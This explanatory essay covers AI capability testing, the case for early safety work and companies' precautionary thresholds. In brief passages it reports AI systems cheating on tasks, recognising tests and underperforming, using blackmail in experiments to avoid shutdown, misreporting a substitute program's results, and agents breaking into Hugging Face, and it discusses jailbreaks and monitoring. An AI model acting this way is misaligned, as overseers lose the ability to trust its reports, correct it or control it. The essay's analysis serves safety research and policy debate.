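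The scoring rules can matter even more. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. A customer who wants a working program should count them as failures. But someone worried about agents breaking out of a restricted computer system can't ignore them, because finding a loophole is also a capability.

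The setup doesn't always make such a difference. METR tested OpenAI's o3 on its newer set of tasks with two harnesses and got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes. Testers can check how much a result depends on the harness by rerunning the test with another one.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because the model alone is often hard to separate from the rest. They accept that, awkwardly, this makes a model seem more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is less awkward for safety, because a better harness does increase what the system can do.

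### The largest possible harm

Estimating the most harm a system could help to cause requires an upper limit on its capabilities, which is the hardest thing to get from a test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves that a system can do something, while a failure may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. A low score can therefore be far below the upper limit. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

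They argue that, for misuse, testers need to find only what human attackers could get a model to do. That is possible in principle if the testers are more skilled than the attackers or have better access, for instance to a version without safety training. Setting an upper limit on the abilities of a system that pursues its own ends is much harder, because the system might use abilities no human has discovered or deliberately do badly in tests.

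Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing can't establish upper limits on AI capabilities. This is right if a limit has to be certain, but failed attempts to find a capability can still be good evidence that a model lacks it. If a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and would find it 80% of the time if it were there, then finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17%. If a second, equally good team works independently and also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%. But nobody knows the detection rate for a new kind of attack, and the teams may not be independent, since both may use the same scaffold or be fooled by the same model.

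The second problem is getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation gap between tests and real use, which arises partly because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model recognises a test, repeating the test won't show how the model would behave in real use.

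Experts can therefore draw very different conclusions about the worst case from the same evidence. After METR's report on Anthropic, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said he personally saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Most people who worry about such disasters think they are more likely to be a few years away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Because of this uncertainty, some companies take precautions before they have shown that a model is dangerous.

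### What better tests could settle

An existing AI system's capability at a specific task can be defined and measured. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in a score, and testers can address each one. First, a model's answers vary between attempts, so testers can repeat the task. Second, the tasks may be badly written or too similar, so testers can improve them and add variety. Third, the test may measure something other than the intended skill, or the model may have seen the answers in training, so testers can use private tasks and compare the scores with results from real work. A hospital can use these methods to get a good measure of how well a model summarises its discharge letters.

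Uncertainty about the overall trend has limits, at least over a year. The forecasts that started from a 12-hour horizon ranged from 39 to 206 hours, which is wide but still useful for planning. Timing people on longer tasks would narrow the range, but it wouldn't show whether the pace will change, because that depends on discoveries and investment that haven't happened yet.

The greatest uncertainty is about which skills future models will have and how much harm they could help cause. More skilled testers can raise the known minimum of an existing model's capabilities and are less likely to miss a danger. But harm also depends on the context in which a model is used, so even a perfect test of the model would leave much of the uncertainty about harm.

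## Can useful safety work be done before a system is built?

The argument from uncertain capability is strongest when it is about future AI systems, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. Critics who apply it to them usually combine two objections. One is that the work isn't urgent, because dangerous systems are a long way off. The other is that it isn't tractable, because a year of effort now would achieve almost nothing. A problem can be urgent but intractable, like an incurable disease, or tractable but not urgent, like a poorly insulated loft in July. Roman Yampolskiy's survey of objections to AI safety work lists the claim that advanced AI is too distant separately from the claim that nobody can do useful safety work today.

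### Turbojets, Mars and magic

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers hadn't invented the turbojet yet, and they eventually made it extremely reliable. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he had no doubt machines would outsmart people, but not for many years. That timeline bears on urgency. He addressed tractability in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, where he called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that people haven't begun to solve because they have no good design for a superintelligent system. He thinks engineers will solve it as they did with airliners, through decades of testing and refinement after they have a system to work on.

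1930 is a poor choice of year for LeCun's example, because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January. Some of the knowledge that later made jets safer was even older. In 1921 A. A. Griffith, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, explained why small cracks weaken glass so much, and engineers later built on his theory to work out how long a cracked metal part can stay in service. LeCun could fairly reply that Griffith wasn't trying to make an engine that didn't exist yet safe, but someone worried about turbojets in 1930 could have found something useful to study, such as how hot, fast-spinning metal breaks.

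Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. In an interview quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said both might matter in hundreds of years, but evil AI was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. He added in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that people hadn't even landed on Mars. He said he had no objection to committees studying the question, as long as he didn't have to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

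Safety work isn't intractable just because the danger is distant, though Ng infers that it is. Astronomers do useful work on the asteroid Bennu, which has a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2182, because they can see it and calculate its path. Nobody can observe future AI, which makes safety work harder. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares developing advanced AI without a plan for controlling it to moving humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe. Engineers planning such a move could start on the air supply before anyone had chosen a landing site.

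Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, objects in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) that nobody can refute claims about an imagined technology far enough beyond today's, because nobody knows its limits. He imagines showing a smartphone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea how it worked and so couldn't tell what it was unable to do. Brooks also expects dangerous machines to arrive only after a long series of less dangerous ones, which would give people time to adapt.

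If Brooks is right, engineers can't design a safeguard against a system with unspecified limits, because such a system can by definition get past any safeguard. But researchers can specify limits. For example, they could study an agent that writes code and uses the internet but can't read an encrypted file without the key. Claims about that agent can turn out to be false, so people can argue about them properly. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, accepts some limits. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* points out that all the computing power in the universe couldn't break a strong modern encryption key by trying every possibility.

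### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents didn't worry him either. He said that the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul that October that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system won't appear suddenly.

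LeCun still expects machines to match people in every domain eventually (LeCun and Manyika 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). To make them safe, he proposed in the TIME interview building fixed objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates those objectives. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design, whereas developers of language models rely on later adjustments.

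LeCun does some safety thinking before a system exists, although for one kind of design. His complaint about leaky sandboxes points to work that doesn't depend on how the system is designed. A company can build a sandbox and pay people to attack it before training the model that will go inside.

### The case for an early start

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared people who work on superintelligence to alchemists, who acted before anyone understood chemistry. MIRI replies that researchers can already tell that some unknowns don't matter. For example, they may not need to understand consciousness to study how a machine solves problems. But this doesn't tell researchers what to work on. MIRI's more useful suggestion is to choose problems that affect many possible systems, and to state vague requirements precisely enough for other people to find the mistakes. Reward hacking, discussed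 in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", is one such problem, since it can affect almost any system that learns from rewards.

MIRI also argues that people lose little by starting early if AI safety turns out to be easy, and lose a lot by starting late if it is hard but possible. This argument leaves out the possibility that early researchers prepare for the wrong kind of system and waste years they could have spent working on harms from the systems already in use.

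Some work also takes a long time however hard people try. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place, and that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose a treaty takes ten years and the system it covers is equally likely to arrive at any time between five and 25 years from now. The treaty has a 75% chance of being ready in time if governments start today, and a 50% chance if they wait five years.

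Waiting would make more sense if people could count on a clear signal to begin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there won't be one. He cites an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three only 38%, apparently because each student saw the others staying calm. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expects no event to make it socially acceptable to act on the risk from AI.

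People can't rely on experts to see a breakthrough coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Bengio recalls that he and most other AI researchers thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. The reaction to the incidents of 2026 also fits Yudkowsky's prediction. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that people could lose control of AI, while LeCun attributed the same events to bad sandboxes.

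### Can people learn from the first failures?

LeCun's plan to refine AI as engineers refined airliners assumes that people will survive the early failures and be able to correct them. In aviation they could, though TIME added an editor's note to his interview saying that trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore, which showed that fatigue was the cause. Other manufacturers learned from the result, and people kept flying.

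In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people must succeed on the first critical try, because a sufficiently powerful system that goes wrong will leave nobody to make a second attempt. Bengio compares safety instructions to laws, which legislators keep amending as companies find loopholes. He says it isn't clear that people would get many rounds of amendments with a system smarter than the best legal team. By contrast, Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) defends the claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detecting problems matters more than preventing them.

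A small chance that a failure is irreparable becomes important when people plan to learn from many failures. If each serious failure had a 1% chance of being irreparable, the chance of getting through 50 without an irreparable one would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 95%. Early work can help make irreparable failures less likely. MIRI says a reasonable plan should avoid having to get everything right first time, for instance by giving systems limited tasks and making them accept correction. Taylor quotes LeCun's reassurance that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and someone has to make sure that the switch works before people need it.

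### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a more general timing problem. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

For example, refrigerator manufacturers began around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants such as sulphur dioxide with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which aren't flammable or poisonous. Nobody considered their effect on the ozone layer. When chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy it, people all over the world were already using them in fridges and spray cans, and governments didn't agree to limit production until 1987.

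Critics of early safety work rely on the first half of the dilemma. The second half is an equally good argument against waiting, so the dilemma alone doesn't favour either side. It depends on the costs and on how well people can guess. Suppose that a safeguard costs 2 to build in now and 20 to add later. There is a 30% chance that anyone will need it, and a 50% chance that today's version will turn out to be the right one. Building it now costs

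2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 5

on average, because the builder may still have to pay for the right one later. Waiting costs 0.3 × 20 = 6. Acting early is cheaper here, but it would cost more than waiting if the chance of guessing right fell below a third.

Collingridge recommended favoring technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be mistakes, rather than trying to predict effects better. For example, a company can still withdraw a new model if it keeps it on its own servers for the first few months, but not if it publishes the weights.

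### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists faced Collingridge's problem before he named it, when they were learning to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1974, Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of experiment. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

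They didn't know whether the new bacteria could make anyone ill, so they sorted experiments into rough levels of risk and recommended stricter containment for the riskier ones, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories with air locks. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Such bacteria reduce the danger from almost any gene put into them, so nobody has to know in advance which genes are harmful. They thought no available containment was good enough for a few experiments.

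The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on these recommendations in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence came in. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and gave them to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

Asilomar shows that experts can agree on precautions while they are still unsure of the hazard, and loosen them later. It is weaker evidence that the precautions prevented any harm, because the danger may always have been small. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later thought the whole response had been excessive. Agreement was also easier because many of the laboratories depended on public grants, hardly any companies were competing to sell the results, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists could already join DNA, so they were not preparing for something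 entirely imaginary, although the first medicine made this way, human insulin, didn't go on sale until 1982.

### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers worked on control before they had a powered aircraft. When they took up flying in 1899, other people had already built wings that could carry a person, and engines were getting lighter. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body, but he died after losing control of his glider in 1896. The Wrights decided that the main unsolved problem was how to balance and steer.

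In 1899 the Wright brothers tested a way of twisting the wings on a kite, and in 1900 they began testing gliders. By the autumn of 1902, they had made hundreds of glides in a machine that the pilot could tilt up and down, roll from side to side and turn left and right. They applied for a patent on the control system in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight.

The Wright brothers could use gliders to work on control before building a powered aeroplane because the two behave much alike, and because they could crash a glider into soft sand at low speed and try again. The closest equivalent for AI is research on smaller, existing models, which is useful only as far as later models resemble them. Good control didn't make flying safe. In 1908 a propeller broke while Orville Wright was flying, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane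 crash.

Manufacturers soon replaced the Wrights' method of twisting the wings with hinged flaps, but pilots still control aeroplanes in the same three directions.

### Generic or specific work?

Suppose a research team can spend the next year on one of two safeguards. The first suits one particular AI design, and is worth 10 if developers build that design and nothing if they don't. The second is generic and is worth 6 whatever they build. If the probability that developers build the particular design is *p*, the specific safeguard is worth 10*p* on average, which is more than the generic one only if *p* is greater than 60%.

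A team that thinks one design is 55% likely should therefore choose the generic safeguard, even though it expects that design to be built. But this relies on the strong assumption that the generic safeguard will work on whatever developers build. If there is a 20% chance that it won't, it is worth only 4.8 on average, and the specific safeguard is better whenever *p* is above 48%. Researchers who call their work generic should be able to say which designs it would fail on.

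The team could also wait until it knows the design and then build the specific safeguard, which would be worth 10 if the team finished it in time. If the generic safeguard is worth 6 under any design, waiting is better only if the chance of finishing in time is above 60%. LeCun expects gradual progress and would presumably put that chance close to 100%, while Bengio would put it lower. They could therefore disagree about what to do this year even if they agreed on every other number. A team with two years can build both, starting with the generic safeguard and adding the specific one once the design is clearer.

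### What happened to early safety research

Developers now train most chatbots with a method that safety researchers helped to develop before modern chatbots existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach a system tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. They showed people two short clips of its behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

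1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

so a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The system then learned to earn high scores. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The systems in that study moved simulated limbs and played video games, and none of them used language. OpenAI's researchers applied the method to a language model in 2019 and to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun himself describes the method as part of how developers train language models.

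The method carried over because it assumes only that the system can learn from a reward and that people can tell which of two results is better. The second assumption gets weaker as models improve, since few people can reliably compare two long computer programs, and people sometimes prefer an answer because it flatters them. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt the method, because it made their models more useful. They might well have invented it later without help from safety researchers.

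Early research also found a weakness that language models turned out to share. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes to pictures that were too small for a person to notice, and found some that made a program label a school bus as an ostrich. Ten years later, Andy Zou and colleagues used a similar search to find apparently meaningless strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. A decade of work on defences hadn't solved the problem.

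Other research assumed a kind of system that developers didn't build. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, examines how to make an agent accept being shut down. The paper's agent chooses whatever action scores highest on a utility function, a formula written by its programmers. If finishing a task scores 100 and shutting down scores 0, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button. If shutting down also scores 100, the agent no longer has that reason, but it has no reason to keep the button working either. The paper contains no fully satisfactory solution.

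The programmers of a language model can't use this method directly, because the model's tendencies come from training on text and on people's ratings, not from a formula they can edit. MIRI, where most of the paper's authors worked, made policy and public communication its priority in 2024 because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. But the paper's question has become practical, since agents built on language models have used blackmail in experiments to avoid being shut down.

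## Can precautions be chosen while a capability is still uncertain?

Developers can also plan for models they haven't built. A company may name a dangerous ability and promise to take certain precautions if one of its models has it. The level of ability that triggers the precautions is called a capability threshold, and the promise is called an if-then commitment. Tests for the most dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, so a good plan also covers what the company will do when it can't tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

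### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments first published in 2023, is a good example of how to construct a threshold. There are five steps:

1. Name a severe harm. Anthropic chose attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and concentrated on pandemics.
2. Describe how a model could contribute. Making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, and a model could help someone through them over a long series of conversations.
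3. Set the threshold. Anthropic set it at the ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific education.
4. Test with a margin, so that a model causes concern before it reaches the threshold.
5. Attach a precaution to every possible result, including "we cannot rule it out".

When a capability is uncertain, the most important precaution is the one for an unclear result. When Anthropic announced stricter protections in 2025, it explained that they were required if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Similarly, a food company might withdraw every batch of biscuits that it can't show to be free of peanuts.

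The company can take all of these steps without knowing how customers will use the model, because it starts from a harm and works back to the abilities that would contribute to it. However, the plan leaves out any harm that nobody named.

McDermid and colleagues describe a similar scheme at Google DeepMind, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. They object that abilities like these are not hazards, because the benefit or risk depends on the application. For example, a model that could acquire the resources to run more copies of itself might use them to draw cats or to look for signs of cancer. This is a good reason not to treat a threshold as a measurement of risk, but a threshold can still be a useful trigger for closer attention, even though it can't distinguish harmful applications from harmless ones.

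### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. Part of the evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, a report on its tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those using the more capable Opus 4. Anthropic divides a group's average score by the control group's to measure "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

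Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but the averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures.

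Anthropic also ran two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would count as reassuring and one above 80% as alarming. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, both between the limits, so its scores alone didn't settle whether it needed the stricter protections. Anthropic judged from all its evidence that it didn't.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to need practice to get them right. It added classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Because making a weapon would take many answers, the main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks (tricks that reliably get around a model's safeguards), and blocking single textbook facts was not a priority.

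Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from thieves. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, copying them would take a thief 100 days, which would give the company time to notice.

The classifiers needed what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing power, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

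### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level.

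The evidence was mixed. On ten very difficult biology questions that depended on finding obscure publications, the agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. But it did no better than o3 on the hardest questions about virology experiments. When it couldn't get a biological design program to work, it wrote its own substitute and presented the results as the original program's. Seven outside experts found that it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set back a fairly experienced person by months.

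OpenAI was cautious mainly because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model seemed only slightly more capable than the last, but several small improvements could together cross it. If every model were 10% more capable than the one before, the eighth new model would be more than twice as capable as the original.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI made its ChatGPT agent refuse requests that might be intended to help someone produce a biological weapon, and set up systems to send suspicious requests to experts for review. An OpenAI staff member quoted in the article thought releasing the agent without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI also offered rewards to people who found ways around its biological safeguards, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. These measures burden biologists whose honest questions look suspicious,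 and reviewing suspicious requests takes up experts' time.

*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. The next month, OpenAI took the same precaution with its GPT-5 reasoning model.

### GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to make a similar decision about cybersecurity. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

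On 7 August, after a few days of tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then isolated the computers on which it tested the model, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard. It also began to monitor Astra for dangerous actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

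Over the following weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but the solutions might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it took control of a computer after the browser opened a single malicious page. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

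OpenAI's precautions were burdensome. It stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. When it announced the rating, it planned to initially give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

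OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspicion to a firm conclusion about Astra. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have spent those days training and testing the model with weaker controls. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a clear answer about biology when it released its model in 2025.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A company doesn't need to know exactly how dangerous a model is to decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Suppose that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, that a safeguard would remove 60% of that harm, and that the safeguard costs 10 units. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the safeguard prevents 600*p* units on average. It pays when

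600*p* > 10

which means when *p* is above about 1.7%.

Suppose three experts put the probability at 3%, 10% and 30%. The safeguard would then prevent an average of 18, 60 or 180 units of harm. All three figures exceed its cost, so the company can adopt it without resolving the disagreement, even though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. If all three estimates were below 1.7%, the company could likewise reject it.

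Testing is valuable when the estimates fall on both sides of the line. Suppose one expert says 0.5% and another says 5%, and the company finds them equally credible. The average is 2.75%, so adopting the safeguard has an expected gain of 16.5 − 10 = 6.5 units. If a test could show which expert was right, the company would adopt the safeguard only if the 5% estimate was right. It would then gain 20 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 10, so the test is worth up to 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 units. The company can also use the safeguard while it runs the test and remove it later, which is roughly what Anthropic proposed for Opus 4.

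The calculation uses the probability of harm, not the probability that the model has a dangerous ability. If there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and a 10% chance that someone would then use it to cause the disaster, the probability of harm is 3% and the safeguard is worth adopting. If the model has only a 10% chance of having the ability, and the chance of misuse stays the same, the probability of harm is 1% and the safeguard is not worth adopting.

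Being unable to rule out a danger is not enough to justify a precaution, because nobody can rule one out completely, and a company that guarded against every conceivable ability would never release anything. The rule needs a limit, such as Anthropic's uplift of 2.8, and somebody has to defend that choice. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, complain that Anthropic didn't explain where its limits came from or publish the scoring rules. They also point out that the upper limit, five times the control group's 25%, would be 125%, which is unreachable if scores can't exceed 100%.

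### Tests that miss a danger

Thresholds depend on tests, which can miss abilities a model has. Companies try to compensate by asking outside experts to look for dangers and by leaving a safety margin below the threshold.

Companies also hope to notice warning signs, such as a model learning to do part of a dangerous task before it can do the whole. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that companies can rely on this. The dangerous ability may appear before the next tests, or it may appear together with the warning sign because one improvement produced both. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests every six, the ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests, so a twofold safety margin would be too small. The company could widen the margin or test more often, but neither would help if the warning sign and the danger appeared together.

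Defenders of thresholds can reply that treating unclear results as positive makes an imperfect test less dangerous. This works only when the test leaves some doubt. If a model does very badly because the testers used the wrong tools, or because it was hiding its ability, the result will look clearly negative and the company won't add protections.

The timing of a test also matters. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, the company can test it after training and delay its release. But a model that acts against its developers' wishes could do harm during training or internal use, before that test takes place. OpenAI's decision to monitor training as well as released products partly addresses this problem.

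### Do test scores predict harm?

A model can also do well in tests without being much help to a real attacker. The best evidence is an experiment in a physical laboratory, reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

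The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also got further through most of the tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

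The experiment couldn't rule out a larger effect on the core sequence, because few people in either group completed it. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing it, the experiment would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since models have improved, users are becoming more skilled, and a real attacker might have better tools.

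The results are still a reason to lower estimates of how much the models of 2025 could help a novice. Whether that should change a decision depends on the original estimate. With the figures used above, the safeguard is still worthwhile if the estimate is halved from 5% to 2.5%, but not if it is halved from 3% to 1.5%.

Ho and Berg had reached a similar view before the experiment began. They thought that a low score on a biology test was reassuring but that a high score was hard to interpret, because the tests left out laboratory skills and access to equipment. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they still considered Anthropic's precautions "largely justified" because the danger was plausible and the evidence couldn't rule it out.

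### The burden on harmless uses

Most people who ask about viruses or software flaws mean no harm. If people send a model ten million harmless requests a day and a classifier wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will block 10,000 harmless requests a day, perhaps to stop a handful of malicious ones. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

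The calculation should include blocked requests and delays. If they raised the cost of the safeguard from 10 units to 40, the safeguard would be worthwhile only if the probability of the disaster were above 6.7%.

Defenders of these precautions reply that companies can reduce the burden, as Anthropic did with its narrow classifiers and exemptions. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's cyber abilities to people who protect computer systems. Such access is especially important in cybersecurity, because the ability that lets an attacker exploit a flaw also lets a defender find it first. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws that Astra found in its V8 test so that the software's maintainers could fix them.

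### Promises that companies can change

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. When Anthropic released Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of changing an earlier promise. A reader of that article wondered whether a model that had reached the threshold really differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that the company hadn't technically broken its word. A precautionary label can therefore protect the public while giving a company more room to argue about its other obligations.

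In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card, the new policy also put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models.

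A serious argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one company pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead. Overall assessments can also consider evidence that a simple threshold leaves out. But they are harder for outsiders to check, and a promise to pause only when ahead offers little protection in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on precautions.

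Anthropic had specified what it would do and then decided it no longer wanted to be bound by that, so none of this shows that uncertainty made the precaution impossible to choose. The problem was incentives, which better tests wouldn't have fixed. Publishing commitments at least lets outsiders see when a company weakens them.

### Resilience

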